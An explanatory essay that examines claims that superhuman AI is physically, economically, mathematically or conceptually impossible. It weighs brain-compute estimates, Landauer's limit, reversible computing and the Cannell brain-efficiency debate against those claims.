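# Arguments that superhuman AI is impossible: physics, cost, proof and concept

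## What kinds of impossibility do skeptics claim, and what evidence bears on each?

Superhuman AI, which many writers call superintelligence, is a machine that does better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) need only be about as capable as a human across most mental tasks. Definitions vary, however. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, puts AGI at the level of the median person. It reserves "superintelligence" for a machine that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010, so outdoing every individual expert alive would not be enough.

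Most of the dispute over superhuman AI is about when it might arrive and what it would do, but some skeptics say it is impossible. They mean at least four different things by this, and evidence against one claim may not weaken the others.

Physical impossibility is the claim that a law of nature rules the machine out, however much anyone spends on it. Tim Dettmers, who works on running large neural networks efficiently, wrote in an online comment that AGI "will be physically impossible with classical computers", meaning computers that do not exploit quantum effects. Economic impossibility is the claim that the machine is physically possible but would cost more than anyone could or would pay. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar argument in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He expects artificial brain tissue to cost so much that it would be cheaper "to just make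 a human".

Skeptics who claim mathematical impossibility hold that a theorem rules out the machine, or one way of making it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is "mathematically impossible" because no obtainable mathematical model can capture a system as complex as a human being. Conceptual impossibility means that the description of the machine is incoherent, like "the largest whole number", so nothing could satisfy it. Kelly's essay also includes a claim of this kind, that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept" because intelligence has many dimensions.

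### Ceilings and requirements

In both the physical and the economic arguments, skeptics claim that the minimum superhuman AI would need exceeds the maximum that a physical law or a budget allows.

Both figures are usually given in units of computation. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. The figures differ so widely that writers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10¹⁸ is three orders of magnitude more than 10¹⁵. Developers use computation for training, which is building a model from data, and for inference, which is running the finished model. Training happens once per model and inference happens every time somebody uses it, so a limit on one need not be a limit on the other.

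Dettmers's argument fits this form, with a ceiling set by hardware. Nobody can build structures smaller than atoms, and a chip can shed only so much heat per unit of area. Because signals travel no faster than light, adding chips to a cluster stops helping past a certain size. Dettmers allows about two more orders of magnitude of capability and calls anything beyond that wishful thinking. The estimate of the computing power required to run the algorithms of a human brain goes back to a 2015 blog post. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, quotes it as at least 10²¹ FLOP/s and disputes it.

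An argument like this succeeds only if the computation it says is required is the minimum for every possible program. Suppose, with invented figures, that physics limits any machine to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and that simulating a brain neuron by neuron takes 10²² FLOP/s. The simulation needs a hundred times more than the limit, so no amount of money will make it possible. Now suppose that a different program, which doesn't copy neurons, does the same mental work with 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The limit and the estimate for the simulation are still correct, but the machine is possible because this program needs only a thousandth of the limit. To establish impossibility, the skeptic would have to show that no program can do the work with 10²⁰ FLOP/s or less. Mathematicians call such a result a lower bound, and lower bounds are hard to prove because they must cover programs that nobody has thought of yet.

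A commenter on Byrnes's post raised the same objection to Dettmers, arguing that the computation needed to simulate a brain is an upper bound on what human-level AI needs, whereas a case for impossibility needs a lower bound. The commenter's example was convolution, an operation that slides one signal along another and adds up the products. Some part of the brain may do this by brute force, where a programmer would use a shortcut, the fast Fourier transform. For two signals of a million points each, brute force takes about 10¹² multiplications and the shortcut about 10⁸. Nobody has shown that comparable shortcuts exist for the whole of human thought, so the objection does not establish that human-level AI is feasible. It is still enough to defeat a claim of impossibility.

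The computation needed for a given capability also falls as methods improve, a gain known as algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate that this efficiency grows by about 3 times a year. Computation per dollar grows by about 1.5 times a year and investment in hardware by about 2.5 times, so together the three factors have increased "effective compute" by roughly an order of magnitude a year. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could eventually add about 12 orders of magnitude, and that chips would add about 6 if they approached Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy efficiency of computation. These are rough guesses about distant technology, but if they are anywhere near right, an argument that assumes today's methods ignores the software gains, which are the larger of the two.

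### Any machine, one method, or a deadline

Claims of impossibility also differ in scope. A skeptic may mean that no machine could be superhuman, that one method of building superhuman AI will fail, or that no one will build it within a given time or budget. People often quote one of these claims as though it were another.

Landgrebe and Smith's claim of impossibility covers any machine. They say that their argument has nothing to do with the speed of computers, and that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult". Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has made a much narrower claim that sounds just as absolute. In an essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning, he argued that language holds only a small part of human knowledge, so models that learn from text would fall short of human intelligence "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe" (quoted in The Decoder's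 *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI*). LeCun thinks a different method could work, and he described one in an April 2026 lecture (reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026), so he does not belong among those who think superhuman AI is impossible. Claims about a single method also stop applying when developers change the method, as they have done by adding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

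Dettmers's claims have changed in scope. The 2015 post had a time limit, calling a technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, unlikely "in this century". The later comment is about classical computers in general. Dettmers expects the best chance of AGI around 2035 to 2037 if quantum computers work out, and no AGI ever if they don't. By AGI Dettmers means a system that makes no "silly" mistakes. If AGI only had to solve problems better than humans on average, Dettmers would largely share a colleague's forecast of when it will come. Dettmers even allows for machines "superior in many aspects" to people. The most categorical of the physical claims is therefore about something rather different from superhuman AI, and a machine that beat the best humans at nearly everything but occasionally made an absurd error might not contradict it.

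The computer scientist Cal Newport writes in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that nobody knows whether superintelligent machines are possible, that they are many innovations away if they are, and that scaling up language models will not produce them. These claims differ in scope, and one can accept all three and still expect superhuman AI eventually.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport argues that the book defended in Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper treats the lack of a known method as proof that no method exists. The book states that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". Rapaport replies that this shows, at most, a practical impossibility with current mathematics. The stronger conclusion would require an argument that every other type of model is logically impossible,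 and he does not find one in the book.

### The brain as an existence proof

An existence proof shows that something is possible by giving an actual instance of it, and there are billions of instances of human-level intelligence. The human brain is made of matter and runs on about 20 watts, so no law of nature forbids matter from being as intelligent as a human on that much power. Any derivation of a physical limit that would also rule out the brain contains a mistake. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a skeptical talk, starts from the same point, listing "the simple observation that thinking minds exist" as the first premise of the case it examines.

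None of this shows that silicon can do the same, and Dettmers cites the 20 watts in support of the skeptical side. Dettmers argues that the brain packs its computation more densely than any chip ever will, since silicon that dense would overheat, and nobody could manufacture it even if cooling were free. Growing a brain from biological parts would require understanding it at the level of proteins, and Dettmers thinks our instruments are too large for that. However, a machine does not have to fit in a skull or run on 20 watts. A data center that draws 100 megawatts has five million times the brain's power supply, so it can use energy much less efficiently. But that helps only if the work can be spread over a great many chips, and Dettmers denies this in the argument about cluster size.

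The existence of the brain is also consistent with Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They are strict materialists and accept that the brain is a physical system, but they deny that anyone could obtain a model of it good enough to run on a computer. They point out that a full physical description would have to cover the quantum state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles.

The brain also doesn't show that anything can be smarter than a human. Kelly asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence "is not us". Biology offers no direct evidence, but it offers a fair amount of indirect evidence. Evolution was limited to brains that their owners could feed and that would fit through a birth canal, and engineers work under neither constraint. It would be a strange coincidence if the best design under those constraints were also the best design without them. Genewein and colleagues add that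 digital systems can run faster on better hardware, hold far more in working memory, and make exact copies of themselves, memories included. Kelly's own list of possible minds begins with one like a human's, "just faster in answering". The case for superhuman AI therefore depends mostly on whether a computer can reach human level, since it would be surprising if one that did had to stop there.

### Evidence for and against each kind

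A skeptic who claims physical impossibility has to derive the ceiling from accepted laws and show that the requirement is a lower bound. An opponent can refute the claim by measuring a device that exceeds the supposed ceiling or a program that needs less than the supposed requirement. Ceilings that come from present engineering, such as the low yield of stacked memory chips that Dettmers also mentions, may rise as factories improve, while those that come from laws of nature, such as the speed of light, will not. In the same comment, written in 2021 or earlier, Dettmers also forecast that hardware would hit its limits "within a couple of years" and that models would then improve little. Models have improved enormously since, so the forecast failed, though a higher ceiling may still exist. Dettmers has kept to the conclusion, most recently in a December 2025 post titled *Why AGI Will Not Happen*.

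The evidence on economic impossibility is prices and what people turn out to be willing to pay. Researchers estimate future costs partly from scaling laws, which are curves fitted to measurements of how a model's performance improves with more computation, data and size. These curves describe past data, and simple versions have sometimes failed to hold. Falling prices can quickly overturn a cost argument. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of 4 each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. An economic impossibility would be confirmed only if prices stopped falling while the required computing was still unaffordable.

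An argument from mathematical impossibility needs a valid proof whose terms match something in the world. The second requirement usually causes the trouble, for optimists as well as skeptics. Some optimists appeal to the universal approximation theorem, according to which a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith correctly object that the theorem guarantees only that such a network exists. Training on a finite amount of data might never find it. Theorems about limits need the same scrutiny. Genewein and colleagues note that results about the difficulty of computational problems often concern the worst case, and that approximate methods often do well with far less computation than that case would require.

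Skeptics who claim that superhuman AI is conceptually impossible hold that there is nothing definite to test, so no experiment can settle the claim directly, and the evidence is an analysis of definitions. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that general intelligence makes sense only relative to a set of tasks, a weighting of those tasks, a way of scoring them and a budget, and that a claim that leaves out the weighting is "formally ill-posed". General intelligence is a disputed idea, but this particular objection can be met by naming the tasks and the terms of the comparison. A skeptic who still finds the idea incoherent then has to show what is incoherent about the more specific definition.

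A working superhuman AI would refute all four claims, because its existence would show that physics allows it, that someone could afford to build it, that no sound proof rules it out, and that the concept is coherent. The current lack of one proves little, since no technology exists until someone builds it.

People would still have to recognize such a machine. They usually test AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, but Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmarks have become unreliable. They cite an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 programming problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems, and signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. Leaked answers inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores.

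Leaked answers cannot explain a solution that nobody had found before. Genewein and colleagues list several such solutions from 2026, including an AI-made proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) asks how, after such results, anyone can dismiss the possibility that AI will surpass people at every cognitive task. He thinks the creative core of mathematics lies in finding and understanding new concepts, which is more than proving theorems. These results refute the claim that machines cannot produce original mathematics, but they do not yet show a machine beating the best humans at nearly all mental work.

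## How close are computers to the limits set by physics?

Physical arguments against superhuman AI usually start from a limit on energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat when it erases one bit of information. k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69.

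Landauer's limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states of the memory become one. The basic laws of physics never merge two states of the world into one, so the difference between them has to end up outside the memory, in the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat.

At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, kT ln 2 is 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a meter, is therefore enough for a little over 3×10²⁰ erasures.

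### The gap between today's chips and Landauer's limit

Chipmakers measure performance in FLOPs, so comparing chips with the physical limit requires an estimate of how many bits each FLOP erases. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of Forethought, a research organization, reason that an operation on 8-bit numbers takes two inputs and produces one output, so it erases at least 8 bits. They round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives a ceiling of 3×10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, compared with about 10¹³ for the chips of early 2025. The gap is a factor of 3 million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

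A newer chip barely changes the result. Nvidia rates Rubin, its main AI chip of 2026, at about 1.75×10¹⁶ 8-bit FLOP/s, and its reported power draw is 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. That is 7.6×10¹² to 9.7×10¹² FLOP per joule, which leaves a gap of 6.5 or 6.6 orders of magnitude. The gap in practice is somewhat wider, because real programs run slower than this peak rate and data centers also use power for cooling and networking.

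The least certain number is the 10 erasures per operation. It includes only the information that the operation as a whole loses, but an ordinary circuit erases bits at almost every logic gate. If a multiplier erases 1,000 bits per operation, the ceiling drops to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP per joule and the gap shrinks to about 4.5 orders of magnitude. The calculation also leaves out the energy chips use to move data, which is a large part of the total.

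Cooling a computer does not lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit once refrigeration is counted. At 30 kelvins, the erasure itself takes a tenth as much energy as at 300, but even an ideal refrigerator needs nine joules of work to move one joule of heat from 30 kelvins to 300, so the total is the same.

Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the current kind of chip can become about 200 times more efficient. The other four orders of magnitude would have to come from devices that nobody manufactures yet, so the size of the gap doesn't predict how much computers will improve.

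### Speed, storage and distance

Other laws limit how fast a machine can run and how much it can store. According to the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a result in quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinct states per second, where h is Planck's constant, or about 6×10³³ per second for each joule. Hans Bremermann had earlier derived a similar limit from mass, about 1.4×10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. Under Jacob Bekenstein's bound on storage, a kilogram of matter in a sphere with a 10-centimeter radius can hold at most about 2.6×10⁴² bits.

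In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied these limits to a one-kilogram, one-liter "ultimate laptop". If all of its mass became energy for computing, it would perform 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits, at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. The laptop, which nobody expects to build, would be some 34 orders of magnitude faster than a Rubin chip, so these limits are too distant to matter in the dispute over superhuman AI.

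The speed of light matters more. Light travels 30 centimeters in a nanosecond, so a signal needs at least a microsecond to cross a data center 300 meters wide. In that time, a chip running at 2 gigahertz goes through 2,000 cycles. Delays like this are part of Dettmers's argument that adding chips to a cluster eventually stops helping.

Signals travel much more slowly in brains than in computers. The fastest nerve fibers carry signals at about 100 meters per second, so a signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to travel 15 centimeters, roughly the length of a brain. Light in an optical fiber travels 300 kilometers in that time, so signals could cross a machine 300 kilometers wide as quickly as they cross a brain. Delay does slow a program if every step has to wait for a distant chip, but it can't keep a large machine below human level.

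### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, and a computer can in principle avoid those. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. A reversible gate keeps enough information for its inputs to be recovered from its outputs. For example, the controlled NOT gate leaves its first bit alone and flips the second if the first is 1. Applying it twice restores the original pair, so it erases nothing, and Landauer's argument sets no minimum for the energy it dissipates.

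Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed in 1973 that whole programs can run this way. A machine can record all its intermediate results, copy the final answer into blank memory, and then go through its steps in reverse, which clears the record without erasing it. The method takes extra memory and roughly doubles the number of steps. Real circuits also lose energy to friction-like effects, which become small only when the circuit runs slowly, so a fast reversible computer may never be practical.

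Landauer's limit alone doesn't prove that machines can never exceed a certain number of FLOP per joule. Someone would also have to show that reversible computing won't work, and nobody has.

### Would superhuman AI need more power than civilization has?

The neuroscientists Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan tried to calculate the power that superhuman AI would need. Their calculation appears in a preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, and a journal article, *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (both 2023). They multiply the power a human brain uses, which they put at 12 watts, by three numbers: how many times less efficient computers are than brains, how many brains the machine has to match, and how far it has to surpass them.

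The efficiency figure comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took more than eight hours at 270 kilowatts, about 30,000 times slower than real time. A human brain has around 10,000 times as many neurons, so the same kind of simulation would draw 2.7 gigawatts and run just as slowly. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that brains are 2.7×10¹³ times more efficient than computers.

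They then require the machine to outdo all 8 billion people together by a factor of three, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result is 7.78×10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the total output of the Sun. If the machine has to outdo only one person, the formula gives 9.7×10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

The article uses 9×10⁸ as the result of dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts, but the correct result is 2.25×10⁸, so its totals are about four times too high. The number of people is also close to arbitrary. In the preprint, Stiefel and Coggan counted 8 million, reasoning that about 1% of people plan and coordinate human activity and spend a tenth of their time on it. Their total was a hundred times lower than in the article, even though they assumed a slowdown ten times larger. Genewein and colleagues would already count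 a machine as superintelligent if it beat tens of thousands of experts, and using that standard would lower the published figure by about five orders of magnitude.

Outdoing even a single person would still take about 240 terawatts, more than ten times what humanity now uses in all forms of energy. The argument depends on Stiefel and Coggan's assumption that a machine can equal human intelligence only by carrying out computation of the same complexity, without "shortcuts" through clever programming. They estimate the required computation from what it would take to simulate the biology of neurons. Like Dettmers's estimate, theirs covers only one method, and another might need far less computation.

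They say that highly simplified model neurons "will certainly not suffice", because a single neuron has elaborate internal chemistry that affects its output. They allow that a machine that reproduced the brain's function without its precise biology might be 1,000 times more efficient, but think this would still be far too little.

Existing AI is a fair test of that claim because it is built from highly simplified model neurons. In early 2025, Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, or roughly 3 to 10 gigawatts. The figure has surely risen, but even 100 gigawatts would be less than 1/2,000 of the corrected requirement for outdoing one person. With the power they have now, AI systems write software for millions of people and have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

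Stiefel and Coggan anticipated part of this objection. They don't count success in limited domains as human-level intelligence, and they wrote in 2023 that building a footpath takes more computing than any AI system could do. This defense is still available to them, but it gets weaker each year. Someone who accepts that a machine can do research mathematics with a tiny fraction of the computing supposedly required for human-level intelligence needs a reason to think that the remaining human abilities need thousands of times more computing.

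Suppose they are right that only a detailed simulation will do. By their figures, simulating a human brain in real time would take about 4.4×10²³ FLOP/s. At Forethought's ceiling of 3×10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, that needs about 15 kilowatts. Simulations use more precise numbers than 8-bit ones, and real circuits erase more than 10 bits per operation, but even 1,000 erasures per operation would raise the power needed to only about 1.5 megawatts, which a small data center could supply. The simulation would be very expensive on present hardware, but no law of physics prevents it from becoming cheaper.

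Stiefel and Coggan would probably accept this. In both versions of their preprint, they say they do not think superintelligence is impossible in principle, despite the "hard" limit in the title, and they suggest that computers made of organic molecules might achieve it.

*Superintelligence as Mathematical Abstraction* (2026), another preprint, goes further and claims that superintelligence is physically impossible anywhere in our universe. It argues from thermodynamics, information theory and combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a search must cover as a problem gets bigger. Such limits do rule out a machine that finds the best answer to every problem, and Genewein and colleagues also say that superintelligence would not be omnipotent. But superhuman AI only has to search better than the best humans, who face the same explosion with 20-watt brains.

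### Is the brain already as efficient as a computer can be?

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neural networks and graphics chips, argued more carefully from the same laws. *Brain Efficiency* (2022) claims that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best possible energy efficiency for a conventional computer of its size. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warns that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, had estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. He pointed to the thousands of ions that a neuron must pump in and out of each stretch of nerve fiber before it can fire again. Cannell replied in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that Yudkowsky had misunderstood how Landauer's limit works.

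Cannell allows around 1 electronvolt for a reliable bit, some 50 times Landauer's minimum, because a switch that uses only the minimum energy gives the wrong result about half the time. He treats a wire, whether metal or nerve, as a chain of segments about a nanometer long, and counts the energy of one reliable bit for each segment the signal passes. On this model, the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt.

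The synapses, the junctions between neurons, add about as much again. Cannell treats each one as an analog device that multiplies two numbers to about 8 bits of precision, and calculates that it must move about 100,000 charged particles for an accurate enough answer. He estimates that the brain runs on 10 watts, so little of that energy could be saved.

The replies focused on the energy needed to send bits along wires. DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous physics writer, objected in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that moving a bit does not erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving it. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

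Steven Byrnes explained why real chips lose so much energy in their wires in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). Charging a wire takes energy in proportion to the square of the voltage. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, and chip designers use the same voltage on the wires because that is simplest. But a signal would stand out clearly from the electrical noise at about 0.7 millivolts, so the wires carry nearly 1,000 times the voltage they need and use about a million times the energy.

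To use the lower voltage, engineers would need a new kind of switch, or a tiny voltage converter at every transistor. Byrnes knows of laboratory demonstrations but does not expect commercial versions soon. So he and Cannell disagree about what physics allows, but much less about near-future chips.

Cannell's lowest figure for the energy used in a wire, about 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) per bit per millimeter, can't be a law of nature, because an existing type of cable can use far less. A commenter called spxtr took the specifications of a 100-meter coaxial cable, an ordinary thick signal cable. Of 1 watt sent in at 5 gigahertz, 0.906 watts turn into heat along the way, and the cable could carry up to 160 billion bits per second. That comes to about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, more than 150 times below Cannell's figure. Nobody could fit such a cable inside a chip, so Cannell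 may still be right about what is practical at that scale.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, organized a prize for checking them. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), he wrote that the debate had made him much more skeptical and that the wire model "seems likely invalid". He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

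DaemonicSigil also disputed how much energy reliability requires. A machine can use a full electronvolt to hold a bit securely and then recover most of it when erasing the bit, losing only Landauer's minimum. Cannell answered that ordinary computers recover none of that energy, that almost nobody works on machines that would, and that he had meant only conventional computers. He conceded that he should say so every time. With that qualification, the claim covers only conventional computers and leaves open how efficient other types could be.

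### What a larger power supply buys

Even if Cannell is right about conventional computers, the brain is efficient for an object that has to fit in a skull and run on food, and computers don't have to do either. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* wrote that birds fly farther per calorie than airplanes, but airplanes have more fuel and are much faster. In reply to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Habryka wrote that a superintelligence could "make a brain the size of a factory".

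Cannell's own numbers support them. He estimates that brain-like hardware running a million times faster than a brain would use about 10 megawatts. He treats this as a reason brains are slow, since a brain-sized object using that much power would become hotter than the surface of the Sun if it could lose heat only by radiation. But chips and brains lose their heat to a coolant, and a machine can be spread over a whole building. One commenter calculated that water flowing at 100 meters per second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square meters could carry away 400 megawatts.

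Today's chips could not reach that speed, because they keep most of their memory separate from their processors and spend much of their time and energy moving data between the two. Cannell estimates that a brain-sized network would fill the memory of about 1,000 graphics chips from 2021. Those chips would run about 1,000 copies at human speed, but could not run one copy 1,000 times faster. Each copy would use about 1 kilowatt.

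At 1 kilowatt per copy, 5 terawatts, which is somewhat more than the world's electricity supply, would run 5 billion copies. A more pessimistic estimate, in a comment on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), is 20 kilowatts per copy, which would allow 250 million. Cannell expects machines to surpass people. He set out to refute the idea that an AI could make itself vastly more efficient within days.

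Cannell, like Stiefel and Coggan, thinks the brain is extraordinarily efficient, but their estimates of the power a machine needs to match one brain differ by more than ten orders of magnitude. The difference has little to do with thermodynamics and comes mainly from what they count as necessary computation. Stiefel and Coggan include simulating the biology of each neuron, while Cannell counts roughly one multiplication each time a signal reaches a synapse.

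Physics does cap intelligence, because any machine has a finite supply of energy and can do only a limited amount of computation with it. Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could eventually give AI chips about 300,000 times the energy they used in early 2025. Combined with the 3-million-fold gain from better chips, that would allow nearly a trillion times more computation, before any improvement in software and without reversible computing. For the cap to lie near the human level, almost all of that extra computation would have to be useless for thinking. Returns may diminish that sharply, but neither Landauer's limit nor the speed of light implies it, so a skeptic would have to show it from how intelligence grows with computation.

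## Does the brain compute too much for a machine to match?

In 2015, Tim Dettmers argued that the brain computes so much that machines are unlikely to catch up this century. In December 2025, Dettmers argued that computers have almost stopped improving, so further progress will soon require more resources than anyone can supply. The later argument includes dates, some of which have arrived.

### The estimate of 10²¹

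A neuron receives signals at its synapses, which sit on the branches of tree-like fibers called dendrites. The branches do some processing of their own before anything reaches the body of the cell. Dettmers compared this to a convolutional network, a type of AI program that slides small filters over an image, and counted the operations that such a network would need to do the work of every neuron in the brain:

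8.6×10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 1.075×10²¹ FLOP/s

| Factor | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| 8.6×10¹⁰ | neurons in an adult brain |
| 200 | time steps per second |
| 10,000 | synapses on each neuron |
| 5 | recent time steps that still matter at a synapse |
| 5 × 50 | branches per dendrite, times dendrites per neuron |
| 5 | recent time steps that still matter at a branch |

Dettmers estimated that the fastest supercomputer of 2013 managed 5.8×10¹⁴ FLOP/s on practical work, nearly two million times less than the estimate of 10²¹ for the brain. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had expected computers to match the brain by about 2020 and human-level AI to follow by 2030. Dettmers thought these dates rested on outdated neuroscience, and that even 10²¹ was too low because it left out the proteins and genes that change how a neuron responds.

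Steven Byrnes objected mainly to Dettmers multiplying a neuron's 10,000 synapses by its 250 branches, which gives 2.5 million combinations, because each synapse sits on only one branch. A program could add up the signals on each branch and then combine the branches. That takes about 10,000 operations for the synapses and 250 for the branches, roughly 240 times fewer than 2.5 million.

Dettmers also paired five recent states of the synapse with five recent states of the branch, which multiplies the total by 25. Byrnes would instead store the neuron's current state and update it at every step, much as you can track the water level in a leaky bucket without remembering when each cup went in. This reduces the factor of 25 to about 1. Byrnes cuts the total by roughly another factor of ten because, at any given moment, most synapses have been silent for hundreds of milliseconds and a program can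 skip them.

These corrections make the total about 50,000 times lower. Byrnes asked readers not to treat 10²¹ divided by 50,000 as his estimate, since he was criticizing one calculation and had no figure of his own. He deferred to Joseph Carlsmith's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. The report compared many ways of estimating the computation needed to match a brain. Most gave 10¹² to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and 10²¹ was at the extreme upper end. Byrnes answered the point about proteins and genes by saying that building brain-like AI is far easier than understanding the brain. He admitted that this was a clash of intuitions and not a rigorous argument.

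Another problem with the estimate comes from Dettmers's own description of the brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains about 100 million very large neurons called Purkinje cells. Dettmers estimates that each has about 100,000 synapses and 10,000 branches. If we multiply synapses by branches, these cells alone need about 5×10²⁰ FLOP/s, although they make up only about 0.1% of all neurons. Dettmers accordingly wrote that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computation, but also that the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, performs almost all of the brain's important functions.

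If both statements are true, most of the 10²¹ has little to do with what makes people intelligent. One medical case offers some support for this. In 2014, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had no cerebellum but only mild to moderate problems with movement and speech.

About 61,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips would supply even the full 10²¹ at their rated 8-bit speed, drawing 110 to 140 megawatts. Real programs run well below the rated speed, so it might take 300,000. Dettmers also measured supercomputers with a stricter test that penalizes slow communication between processors, and a cluster of AI chips would do much worse on it. Still, a very large data center now provides roughly the amount of computation that was supposed to put human-level AI out of reach for a century.

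### Simulating a brain and matching one

Dettmers estimated that the brain performs at least 10²¹ FLOP/s. But matching a brain's abilities can take far less computation than simulating it. A person takes a minute or more to multiply two eight-digit numbers on paper. Simulating that person's brain for a minute at 10²¹ FLOP/s would take 6×10²² operations, while a computer can multiply the numbers in one operation.

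Arithmetic is an extreme case, because evolution never shaped the brain for it. Dettmers's best reply is that brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have removed most of the waste from abilities it did shape, such as seeing, moving and dealing with other people. Dettmers called it "rather naïve" to expect programs that need much less computation from researchers who do not yet understand how the brain learns. A commenter on Byrnes's post made the compatible point that reaching human level at socializing probably takes more computation than reaching it at solving integrals.

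This is a good reason to expect some abilities to require a lot of computation, but it does not show that they require as much as a simulation of the brain would. Natural selection favored circuits that cells could build and a body could supply with energy, and a design that is efficient for cells may be inefficient to imitate on a chip. Dettmers partly conceded this when discussing the comparison with airplanes, which fly without copying the details of a bird, agreeing that AI need not copy every detail of the brain. Dettmers said the real difficulty is deciding which details to copy.

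Dettmers also complained that nobody can refute the claim that better algorithms exist, since people can only confirm it by finding them. He is right, and this makes the claim a poor basis for a forecast, but anyone who says human-level AI is impossible still has the burden of proof.

In his later *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes treats the brain's computation as a good upper bound on what AGI needs, and adjusts one of Carlsmith's methods to give lower estimates. Opinions still vary widely. Byrnes notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the requirement to be extremely small, while forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected it to be orders of magnitude above Byrnes's own figure.

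Present AI systems give a rough idea of how much computation some abilities require. A language model needs about two FLOPs per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) for each token, or piece of text, that it produces. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their best models, but one that used a trillion parameters for every token and wrote 100 tokens a second would need 2×10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about five million times less than Dettmers's figure for a brain. Ten thousand copies working together on a hard problem would still need about 500 times less than his figure.

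Systems built this way now do original mathematics. Perhaps this, like multiplication, needs little computation, though until recently most people would have ranked it among the hardest things a mind can do.

### The cost of moving data

Dettmers's 2025 post, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, starts from the fact that a computer has to bring pieces of data together before it can combine them. The argument hardly depends on how much the brain computes. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but how efficiently a chip can fetch data depends on distance. Dettmers gives the example of caches, the stores of memory on a chip. Small caches next to the processor and larger ones farther away use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals have to travel farther. Memory already takes up most of a chip's area. Dettmers writes that a manufacturer could easily put 10¹⁹ FLOP/s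 on one chip, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough to be useful.

Dettmers also claims that the performance of GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that run most AI) relative to their cost peaked around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have added features that each give a one-time gain, such as faster memory, special circuits for multiplying matrices, and arithmetic on shorter numbers. An 8-bit number takes half the space of a 16-bit one, so a chip can move and multiply about twice as many. Using 4-bit numbers doubles the rate again but leaves little room for further halving. Dettmers has done research on this question, and it is the most convincing part of the case.

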